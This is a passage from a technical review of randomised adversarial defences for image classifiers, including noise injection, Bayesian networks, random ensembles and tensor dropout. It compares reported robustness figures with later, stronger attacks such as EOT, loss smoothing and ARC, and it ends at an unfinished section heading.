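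| Adversarial, full PNI | on | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| Adversarial, full PNI | off | 85.48% | 42.55% | 31.45% |

PNI appears to add almost seven points to the robust accuracy of adversarial training, but with the noise switched off, the same trained weights score almost eight points below plain adversarial training (last row). Using the noise only during training therefore made the classifier less robust, although PNI's half-clean training mix could explain part of the deficit if the baseline trained only on attacked images. PNI without noise was less robust than plain adversarial training in six of the seven network sizes that He and colleagues tried. The exception was a 56-layer network, which scored 41.6% without noise, compared with 40.1% for plain adversarial training.

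They also moved the noise to other places in the network:

| Noise on | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 31.45% |
| Input image | 85.10% | 43.25% | 34.87% |
| Outputs of each layer | 85.22% | 43.83% | 33.93% |
| Inputs of each layer | 84.66% | 43.63% | 33.53% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12% | 43.57% | 33.23% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33% | 43.80% | 33.30% |

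Weight noise gives the best result with the noise on. He et al. suggest that this is because it disturbs each connection separately, whereas activation noise disturbs only whole units. With the noise off, however, weight noise gives the worst result, and input noise, which is the weakest with the noise on, gives the best. One would expect this pattern if the noise weakened the attacks during training as well as at test time, because a network trained on weaker attacks should end up with slightly higher clean accuracy and less robustness.

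### Clean accuracy as evidence

He and colleagues acknowledged that the drop without noise could suggest gradient masking, but argued against it. One of their arguments was that a defence that works by regularising the network should raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. PNI raised both, whereas a competing defence, Adv-BNN, raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, which led them to suspect it of masking.

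The noisy linear classifier from earlier shows that gradients can mislead an attacker even when clean accuracy is almost unaffected. For a mid-grey image with a score of 0.9, the classifier is wrong less than 0.1% of the time if the image is unaltered. An attack along the true gradient pushes the average score just below zero and raises the error rate to about 59%. An attack based on a single draw of the noise is a third weaker and raises it to only about 19%. The noise affects the attack more because a sign attack needs the right sign for each pixel, while classifying an unaltered image correctly requires only that the sum of all the noisy contributions come out right.

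Experiments on already trained networks support the same point. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) added a little Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.3%, and the paper attributed a significant gain in robustness to the noise. Noise added after training cannot have regularised that training, yet it produced the combination that He and colleagues treat as a sign of regularisation. But in a similar experiment by Dhillon and colleagues, more noise only lowered accuracy under attack.

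PNI also passed the checks for the warning signs listed in *Obfuscated Gradients*, though some of the checks were weak. For the check on random sampling, He and colleagues sampled no random changes, reasoning that this was unnecessary because PGD could break the network with a larger budget. Accuracy levelled off at about 40 steps of PGD and stayed above that of plain adversarial training up to 100 steps, but every step used only one draw of the noise. Their black-box test used ZOO, which estimates gradients by comparing the scores of slightly different images. Its success rate on 200 images fell from almost 80% on an adversarially trained network to 58% with weight noise. Weight noise also disturbs those comparisons, so the result does not show whether the network was more robust or only masked its gradients.

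Their results were mixed with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. On a ResNet-20 with four times the usual width, the average change needed was 1.95 with PNI and 1.97 with plain adversarial training, although PNI had a three-point advantage under PGD. On the larger ResNet-18, the average was 2.62 with PNI and 2.39 with plain adversarial training.

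### Later attacks on PNI

In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these attacks with EOT. On ResNet-18, PNI kept 49.42% accuracy under seven steps of PGD and 48.65% when each step averaged over 80 draws of the noise. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 43.9%. This is the best evidence in PNI's favour because 80 draws is a generous number, although seven steps is not many.

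The same paper also reports results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on PNI, which at first left accuracy at 66.9%. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image, so accuracy that high means it failed. Like FAB, it stops too close to the decision boundary to work reliably on a random network. When Jeddi and colleagues required the attack to cross the boundary by an increasing margin, accuracy fell to 0.8%.

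A later paper attributed PNI's limited robustness to its noise shrinking during training. Its method adds noise to the activations instead and learns a separate noise size for each activation. It uses a loss term that favours more noise and sets a minimum noise size, an idea extended in later work on constrained random weights. Its accuracy was 56.06% under PGD and 53.34% with 80 draws.

PNI did much worse on larger photographs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) trained a 50-layer network on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first with one noise draw per step and then with 25.

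| Budget | Defence | Clean | PGD, 1 draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 82.90% | 65.44% | (fixed network) |
| 2/255 | With PNI on the weights | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 78.12% | 50.94% | (fixed network) |
| 4/255 | With PNI on the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

PNI seems to add five to ten points of robust accuracy when the attack uses one draw, but with 25 draws it is three to six points worse than no noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type, including a transformer attacked with only five draws. In all 16, PNI raised clean accuracy and left robust accuracy under EOT below the baseline. This result is hard to reconcile with the argument from clean accuracy, and again looks like the effect of adversarial training with a weakened attack. Restarts may account for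 some of the deficit, because repeated attempts hurt a random network more than a fixed one. They cannot explain the drop from one draw to 25, since both attacks used five restarts.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, attacked PNI on CIFAR-10 in another way. They argue that noisy networks have a rugged loss surface, on which the gradient at one point says little about points nearby. Their attack averages over copies of the image with Gaussian noise ξ added, as well as over draws of the weights:

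$$\hat g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(w_{j},\, x+\xi_i,\, y)$$

With m = n = 16, ten steps of this attack reduced PNI's accuracy from 49.4% to 34.8%. A hundred steps of PGD reduced it to 31.4% without smoothing and 13.7% with smoothing.

In a separate comparison of ten-step attacks, plain PGD left 50.6% accuracy, averaging over 16 weight draws (EOT) left 49.1%, smoothing over 16 noisy images left 48.7%, and combining EOT with smoothing left 34.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that smoothing and EOT serve different purposes. However, the combined attack computes 256 gradients per step, while EOT and smoothing alone each compute 16, and their wider search went no higher than 32 for either method alone. With the gradient variance from the earlier example, increasing the number of draws from 16 to 256 would raise the cosine similarity with the true gradient from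 0.37 to 0.85, so EOT alone with 256 draws might have done nearly as well as the combined attack.

The 13.7% figure should be treated with caution because Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained every network and did not include plain adversarial training in the comparison. Under the same attack, a wider PNI network kept 31.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, so the result probably depends a good deal on how each network was trained. The 13.7% figure also conflicts with He and colleagues' report that accuracy levelled off at 40 steps. None of these later tests used AutoAttack. There is strong evidence that PNI makes adversarial training worse on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its advantage held with many noise draws at seven steps, but it has not been shown to hold with many draws and many steps together.

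### Coloured noise

PNI draws the noise on each weight independently. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let the noise on different weights move together. (Independent noise is "white" and correlated noise "coloured".) A covariance matrix describes such correlations, but a full one would be enormous. An early layer of ResNet-20 has 2,304 weights, and their covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues use

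$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^\top$$

where Λ is diagonal and V has one row per weight and only M columns. With M = 5, as in their main experiments, the same layer needs 13,824 numbers. Sampling takes two independent sets of standard Gaussian draws, ε_D with one entry per weight and ε_C with M entries:

$$\epsilon = \Lambda^{1/2}\epsilon_D + V\epsilon_C$$

The first term is independent noise, as in PNI. The second adds random amounts of five learned patterns, each spread over the whole layer. The covariance has a low-rank part, but the noisy weight matrix generally keeps its full rank. Setting M = 0 leaves only the independent noise.

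| Network and attack | Defence | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 7 steps | Adversarial training | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| ResNet-20, 7 steps | PNI on weights, retrained | 82.84% | 46.11% |
| ResNet-20, 7 steps | Coloured noise on weights | 78.48% | 48.84% |
| ResNet-20, 7 steps | Coloured noise on activations | 83.41% | 45.47% |
| WideResNet-28-4, 10 steps | Adversarial training | 86.08% | 38.58% |
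| WideResNet-28-4, 10 steps | PNI | 84.63% | 53.34% |
| WideResNet-28-4, 10 steps | Coloured noise on weights | 84.42% | 55.76% |
| WideResNet-28-4, 10 steps | MMA, no noise | 86.24% | 54.86% |

On the small network, coloured noise gains 2.7 points over PNI under PGD but loses 4.4 points of clean accuracy. The retrained PNI network also has lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, so it does not reproduce the improvement that He and colleagues relied on. On the larger network, MMA, a form of adversarial training that adjusts the size of the attack to each image, comes within a point of coloured noise. MMA's results varied by more than a point between runs, and its network is fixed, so sampling noise cannot inflate its measured accuracy.

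Zheltonozhskii and colleagues did not report a test with EOT, but they increased the number of PGD steps, and accuracy with coloured noise settled at about 33%. They take this as confirmation that the robustness is real, because accuracy did not fall to zero. But the test probably used the small network, in which case the defence lost a third of its reported robust accuracy and ended up below plain adversarial training against seven-step PGD. Masking would produce such a decline, because taking more steps with fresh noise averages out some of the randomness.

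The defences ranked in opposite orders in two black-box tests. Under NAttack, which searches for adversarial examples using only the network's outputs, coloured noise kept 48.91% accuracy, PNI 47.17% and plain adversarial training 33.17%. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues transferred attacks from a second network trained with coloured noise, plain adversarial training kept 58.8%, PNI 54.6% and coloured noise 54.1%. The noisy defences were at a disadvantage in the transfer test because the source network resembled them more closely than it resembled plain adversarial training.

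### Weight-covariance alignment

Weight-covariance alignment (WCA) also learns correlated noise, but it drops adversarial training, which would make it far cheaper to train. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add the noise to the features f(x) that enter the last layer:

$$h(x) = W\big(f(x) + z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \Sigma)$$

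Their argument starts from two classes, where a single weight vector w produces one score. Let m be the margin without noise, which is positive when the network is right. The noise adds a Gaussian term with standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw), so the network is right with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. If an attack can move the margin by at most Δ, the probability of an error rises by at most

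$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). Training therefore adds a term that increases ln(wᵀΣw) for every class, with a penalty on large weights. For weights and noise of limited size, wᵀΣw is largest when w points in the direction in which the noise varies most, which gives the method its name.

The bound limits the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, but noise can shrink that gap by making both poor. Suppose an attack moves the margin from 1 to −1. With s = 1, accuracy on that image falls from 84% to 16%. With s = 10, it falls only from 54% to 46%, but the classifier is nearly guessing. The ordinary classification loss discourages this by making the margins larger, but larger margins usually come with a larger Δ. With two classes, if the noise-free network gets an image wrong, the noisy network gets it right at most half the time.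 High robust accuracy would therefore have to come mostly from f and W, which were trained only on clean images.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Eustratiadis and colleagues reported 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4% under ten steps of PGD with 50 draws per step. Independent noise in the same design gave 55.9%. Averaging the output over ten draws removes most of the noise, yet accuracy was still 68.8%. So either training on clean images had produced a remarkably robust network, or something besides the randomness was defeating PGD.

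Their own results at different budgets favour the second explanation. They compared PGD using 100 random restarts with Square Attack, the black-box attack from AutoAttack:

| Budget in brightness levels | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% |
| Square Attack | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% |

At eight brightness levels, an attack that uses only the network's outputs does 22 points better than one that has full access to the network. PGD lowers clean accuracy by 20 points at one level and by only two more at eight, which suggests that it has no useful gradient to follow on many images. The training loss may be part of the cause, since it favours large noise and the scores must grow to outweigh that noise, which can make the gradient vanish.

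The paper nevertheless concluded that WCA does not mask gradients. For the black-box check, it cited attacks that change one to five pixels, which were less effective than PGD, and did not cite the Square Attack results. For the random-sampling check, it tried 1,000 random changes on each of 100 images on which FGSM had already succeeded, but the useful test is on images where the gradient attacks failed.

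Adding adversarial training to WCA gave 70.4–70.7% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than WCA alone. Adversarial training normally helps a network trained only on clean images a great deal, so the PGD attacks used in training were probably failing too. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained WCA in their later work on smoothing, and its accuracy was 58.6% under 100 steps of PGD and 37.6% when they added smoothing.

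## Bayesian networks and random ensembles: drawing a whole network at random

PNI adds noise to a single set of weights and learns one noise size per layer. A Bayesian neural network learns a separate distribution for every weight, so each draw produces a complete, slightly different network. In a random ensemble, the defender trains two or three networks and picks one at random for each image. Both kinds of defence seemed to do much better than adversarial training until researchers changed the attack.

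### Adv-BNN

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, and uses the training images to narrow it down to a posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution q in its place. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, give each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and choose these numbers by solving

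$$\min_{\mu,\sigma}\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\big[L(w,\,x_n+\delta,\,y_n)\big]\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the adversarial training loss, except that the attacker must find one perturbation that works on average over the networks drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p, multiplied by a factor λ of at most 1 to reduce its weight. This would be the standard variational objective if there were no attack and λ were 1.

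With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s₀, each weight contributes

$$\ln\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12$$

to the divergence. As σᵢ approaches zero this grows without limit, so the noise cannot disappear completely, as it nearly did in most layers of PNI. The growth is slow, though. For a weight with mean zero, reducing σᵢ from s₀ to a hundredth of s₀ raises the penalty from 0 to only 4.1.

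For each batch, training runs PGD with newly drawn weights at every step, then draws the weights once more and updates their means and standard deviations on the attacked images. The finished network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. To classify an image, it averages the class probabilities over several draws. Liu and colleagues found that 10–20 draws were enough.

They tested Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes) and on 143 classes of ImageNet. The budgets in the table are about 9 and 18 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and about 2.5 and 5 for ImageNet.

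| Dataset | Defence | Clean | PGD, smaller budget | PGD, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 45.4% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | Adversarial training | 48.7% | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet-143 | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 39.3% | 24.6% |

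Bayesian weights without adversarial training did not add robustness, so Liu and colleagues credited the combination of the two. They also ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps and found that accuracy hardly changed after 20. But their attack used a single draw of the weights per step. They argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, though extra steps are a poor substitute for extra draws per step, as with SAP.

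### Averaging the gradients

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, replaced the attack's single gradient at each step with the average gradient over several draws of the weights, which is the EOT estimate. Problems in the published code limited the test to STL-10. Zimmermann also retuned ordinary adversarial training to get a stronger baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN against the averaging attack. All attacks ran for 150 steps.

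| Defence | Clean | 9 levels, one draw | 9 levels, averaged | 18 levels, one draw | 18 levels, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | (fixed network) | 10.8% | (fixed network) |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The original Adv-BNN loses its advantage at nine levels and falls slightly behind at 18. The retrained version still leads by 0.6 and 2.6 points, though Zimmermann thinks the choice of training settings could explain this. At 18 levels, the one-draw attack overstates the retrained version's robust accuracy by almost 18 points.

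Zimmermann's baseline gained some of its robustness by giving up clean accuracy, which fell to 53.9% from the original baseline's 63.2%. Adv-BNN falls between these two fixed baselines in clean accuracy and, under the averaging attack, in robust accuracy at both budgets. It may offer a slightly better compromise than either, but the comparison is rough because the baselines faced different attacks. Either way, little of the reported gain of 10 to 14 points remains.

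### Bayesian networks without adversarial training

A separate line of work claims that Bayesian networks resist attacks without adversarial training. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proves that the average input gradient vanishes in the limit of unlimited training data, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) develops the argument for infinitely wide networks. Both proofs assume that real images lie on a smooth surface in pixel space. In the limit, the loss does not change along this surface, so any gradient is perpendicular to it. Every set of weights has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite gradient, so the two gradients cancel in the average.

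Even if this holds exactly, it is a weak guarantee. A zero gradient at the unaltered image means the average loss is flat there, but it could still be much higher a few brightness levels away. Real Bayesian networks are also finite and trained on finite data.

Both papers reported experiments that seemed to confirm the theory. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found two errors in the published code. The code twice applied softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and very large scores caused numerical overflow that set many gradients to exactly zero. On MNIST, the reported accuracy under PGD was 97.0% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes closest to the true posterior, and 93.8% for variational inference. With the errors fixed, these fell to 2.19% and 0.07%.

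Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, three Bayesian versions of ResNet-18 had 93.5–94.8% clean accuracy and 4.2–5.3% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with ten draws per step. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 4.7% accuracy under attack. The team also tested whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty could be used to detect attacked images. PGD defeated this too, even when it was optimised only to change the label, because the network's uncertainty was often lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

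They recommend that testers attack the loss of the average prediction when a network averages its probabilities over draws, and they regard the average of the losses as a weaker target. Suppose there are two classes and three draws. One perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and another gives it 0.45 on every draw. The average loss is 2.37 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attack that maximises the average loss would select the first. But the first leaves the correct class with an average probability of 0.60, so the network still classifies the image correctly, whereas the second causes an error. Zimmermann averaged the gradients of the loss in the earlier tests of Adv-BNN, so a better attack might reduce its accuracy further.

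Feng and colleagues deliberately left out Bayesian networks with adversarial training, and nobody seems to have retested Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 as carefully. More recent work assumes that adversarial training is necessary. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), which tests its image defences on MNIST, treats a Bayesian network trained on clean data as the undefended baseline.

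### A random choice between two networks

A defender who picks one of two trained networks at random for every image gives the attacker a different problem. Take an image of a cat and let the attacker change just two pixel values, by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −1 and 1 in units of the budget. A network answers "cat" when its score is positive. Networks A, B and C have the scores

$$A = 1.5+\delta_1+\delta_2,\qquad B = 1.5-\delta_1+\delta_2,\qquad C = 1.5+0.8\,\delta_1+1.2\,\delta_2$$

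| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each of these networks alone has 0% robust accuracy on this image, because the attacker can fool it. But no perturbation fools both A and B, because their scores add up to 3 + 2δ₂, which is never below 1, so at least one score is positive. If the defender flips a fair coin between A and B after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, expected accuracy on the image is still 50%. If the defender flips between A and C instead, the perturbation (−1, −1) fools both and expected accuracy is 0%, no better than using either alone.

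The 50% is a real gain against an attacker with a single attempt, and no amount of gradient averaging removes it.

This example also defeats the obvious attack, which is to run PGD from the unaltered image along the exact gradient of the average loss of A and B. The two losses have equal and opposite gradients in δ₁, so only δ₂ changes. The attack ends at (0, −1), where both networks are still right, and a tester would report 100% accuracy. A random starting point solves the problem here, but not in general.

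### Boosted adversarial training and the ARC attack

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) used game theory to argue for random ensembles in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treated classification as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter each image. The game penalises the attacker slightly for each image altered, or for the size of the changes. If both sides must play fixed strategies, the game has no equilibrium, because once the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes best.

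Their main theorem shows that any fixed classifier h₁ can be improved by occasionally using a second classifier, h₂, in its place, where h₂ is trained as the best response to the best attack on h₁. This mixture has a strictly lower penalised error rate than h₁ alone. In a small illustrated example, an attacker can fool the ordinary classifier on 8 points, an adversarially trained one on 7, and the mixture on an average of 6.5.

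For every fixed classifier, some random classifier is better. The theorem does not show that a single random classifier beats every fixed one, and it does not rule out another fixed classifier that beats the mixture.

In boosted adversarial training, Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second in the ordinary way on adversarial images made against the first, then chose between them at random with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD rose from 42% for the adversarially trained network alone to 55% for the mixture, and clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. With only two networks, the attack could compute the average gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

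This attack still made the defence look more robust than it was. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the defence and measured 61.10% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks, compared with 45.66% for the first network alone. The mixture's true figure must be lower. It used the first network about 90% of the time, and PGD fooled that network on 54.34% of the images. If an attacker ignored the second network, the mixture would classify those images correctly at most about one time in ten. Even if it classified every other image correctly, its accuracy could not exceed 45.66% + 0.1 × 54.34%, or about 51%.

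The attack fails partly because a higher average loss doesn't always mean more errors when the defender draws a single network. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), where a negative score means an error. A perturbation that leaves two networks with a score of 0.1 each has an average loss of 0.64 and fools neither. One that leaves them with scores of −0.1 and 5 has an average loss of only 0.38 but fools the mixture half the time. A search that finds a higher average loss can therefore produce a worse attack. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, adding a random start and ten restarts to PGD raised the measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%.

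Their own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most likely. It treats each network as linear near the current image, finds the closest decision boundary, and adds a perturbation large enough to cross it despite those already added for other networks. It then scales the total perturbation back to the permitted size and keeps the change only if the expected accuracy of the mixture does not rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that ARC fools at least one network whenever that is possible, and that PGD on the average loss does not guarantee this.

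| Network and dataset | Single network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (ε = 4/255) | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the mixture's lead of roughly 10 to 15 points over the single network becomes a deficit of three to five points. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities for the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, always using the first network was the most robust choice under ARC.

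They also tried a mixture designed to resemble A and B, using three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes attacks on one network unlikely to work on another. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on attacks made for the others. An equal mixture of the three had 43.36% accuracy under PGD on the average loss but only 14.88% under ARC, which means that on average more than 2.5 of the three networks misclassified each attacked image. An attack that fools all three networks therefore usually exists, even though an attack built for one rarely works on the others.

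### When a random choice beats every fixed network

The same two researchers later worked out exactly when two networks are better than one. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of the two networks under attack. Let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but never both with the same perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a random choice beats the better network if and only if

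$$P > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

The best mixture then always chooses each network with probability ½, which gives an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). Unequal probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1 are never uniquely best. This error rate is at least half that of the weaker network. The second network in boosted adversarial training is not robust on its own, so a mixture that improved on the first network could reach at most 50% robust accuracy.

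The theorem suggests training networks that are about equally robust but vulnerable in different ways. Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a training method based on this idea, BARRE, and report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training and of ensembles that run every network on every image. They stress that a random ensemble needs less computation because it runs only one network per image.

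Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend the analysis to any distribution over networks, including those that weight noise produces. For each image they define the "matching penny gap" as the share of networks that the attacker could fool individually, minus the largest share that one perturbation can fool together. They prove that

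$$\text{error rate of the mixture} = \text{average error rate of its members} - \text{average gap}$$

For A and B the gap is 1 − ½ = ½, and for A and C it is zero. The mixture beats the best fixed network in the family exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member and the best one. Weight noise therefore helps only if the draws are vulnerable in different directions. If the noise only shifts a decision boundary parallel to itself, the gap is zero and the best single draw does at least as well.

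It is easier for a random ensemble to beat every network in its family than to beat every possible fixed classifier, which is impossible with only two classes. Suppose one fixed classifier answers "cat" if either A or B does, and another answers "cat" only if both do. On the cat image above, the first classifier is always right and the attacker can always fool the second. On an aeroplane image where the attacker can fool either network but not both, the attacker can always fool the first classifier and the second is always right. Checking the remaining cases shows that the coin flip's error rate is the average of these two classifiers' error rates, so the better of them is at least as robust as the coin flip. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the general version, in which the fixed classifier computes the probability that a random draw answers "cat" and compares it with a threshold. If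 a family of classifiers contains these "either" and "both" combinations of its members, a random ensemble drawn from it offers no advantage.

The fixed classifier may require much more computing, because it has to run both networks or, for continuous noise, estimate a probability from many draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a defender who adds noise to the images can draw a set of noise samples once and reuse it with little loss of robustness. The number of samples that is enough grows with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from. If the attacker can change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight whole brightness levels, that logarithm is about 8,700.

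With three or more classes, a random classifier can beat every fixed one. For example, suppose five images form a ring, labelled cat, dog, cat, dog and aeroplane, and the attacker can turn any two neighbours, but no other pair, into the same altered image within the budget. A fixed classifier must give each shared image a single label, so it is wrong for one of the two neighbours. No two neighbours can both be safe, so at most two of the five images are, and robust accuracy is at most 40%. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels by coin flip is right half the time on every image, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Two classes could not produce this ring, because the labels would have to alternate around an odd number of images.

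*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such arrangements. It identifies three structural conditions that the data must satisfy for randomness to help, and constructs several distributions where randomness substantially lowers the best achievable error rate.

Photographs probably do not behave like this at the usual budget. Two neighbours in the ring differ by at most 16 brightness levels in any pixel value, and pictures of different things are rarely that similar. If no two images of different classes are that close, some fixed classifier could in principle make no errors under attack, and a random one cannot improve on it. Nobody knows how to train that classifier, so the practical case for random networks depends on whether training can find a good mixture more easily than an equally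 good fixed network.

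## Tensor dropout: random rank in the final layer

A layer built from R components contains 2ᴿ smaller layers, one for each subset of components that random deletion could leave. Tensor dropout draws one of these subsets at every pass. Kolbeinsson, Bulat and colleagues applied it only to the final layer of a network, so the convolutional layers before it have ordinary fixed weights. The first version of their paper, *Robust deep networks with randomized tensor regression layers* (2019), reports much better resistance to attacks without adversarial training. Weight-covariance alignment had seemed similarly promising, but much of its reported robustness disappeared under a black-box attack.

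### Two ways to factorise a tensor

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of small grids, called channels, one for each feature it has learned to detect. A layer that turns these channels into class scores needs one weight for every combination of row, column, channel and class, so its weights form a tensor with four indices, or modes.

The canonical polyadic (CP) factorisation writes such a tensor as a sum of R rank-one components:

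$$\mathcal W = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r \circ v_r$$

Here a, b, c and v are vectors along the four modes, and ∘ means each entry of the component is the product of one entry from each vector. The earlier toy matrix, with components of size 3 and 1, is in CP form with two modes.

The Tucker factorisation keeps a short list of vectors for each mode and allows every combination of them. A smaller tensor G, the core, holds the coefficients:

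$$\mathcal W = \sum_{p,q,s,t} G_{pqst}\; a_p \circ b_q \circ c_s \circ v_t$$

Two modes, each with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), give four combinations. These are the same four patterns that appeared when Gaussian noise disturbed the toy matrix, and the core of that noisy matrix has the entries 3.15, 1.20, −0.10 and 0.05. CP is the special case in which only matching vectors combine.

### A final layer that keeps the grid

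Kolbeinsson and colleagues used ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Flattening this output gives 100,352 numbers, and connecting each of them to 1,000 classes takes about 100 million weights. ResNets normally avoid this by averaging each channel over its grid, which reduces the count to about two million weights but discards all information about position.

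Kossaifi, Lipton and colleagues (2017), in *Tensor Regression Networks*, proposed a tensor regression layer instead. It keeps the full four-mode weight tensor but stores it in factorised form. A CP version with 500 components needs 500 × (7 + 7 + 2,048 + 1,000), or about 1.5 million numbers. For a Tucker version with ranks R₁ to R₄, the formula in *Tensor Methods in Computer Vision and Deep Learning* (2021) gives

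$$R_1R_2R_3R_4 + 7R_1 + 7R_2 + 2048R_3 + 1000R_4$$

which is about 7.2 million for ranks of 3, 3, 1,024 and 500.

In the CP version, component r multiplies the activations by its pattern a_r ∘ b_r ∘ c_r and adds up the result to get a single number h_r. It then adds h_r times the vector v_r to the class scores. The layer is therefore a small linear network with R hidden units.

### Deleting components

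Tensor dropout draws a mask λ_r for every component, equal to 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ, and uses

$$\tilde{\mathcal W} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\; a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r \circ v_r$$

For a CP layer, this amounts to ordinary dropout on the R hidden numbers h_r. It differs from dropout on the activations because each h_r depends on the whole stack of grids.

In a Tucker layer, every vector in every mode has its own independent mask. A core coefficient has an effect only if all four of its vectors survive, which happens with probability θ⁴. At θ = 0.8 about 41% of the coefficients survive a pass, and at θ = 0.6 only 13% do. The same θ is therefore much harsher on a Tucker layer than on a CP layer. (Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tried a variant that samples a fixed number of vectors with replacement.)

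### The penalty hidden in the masks

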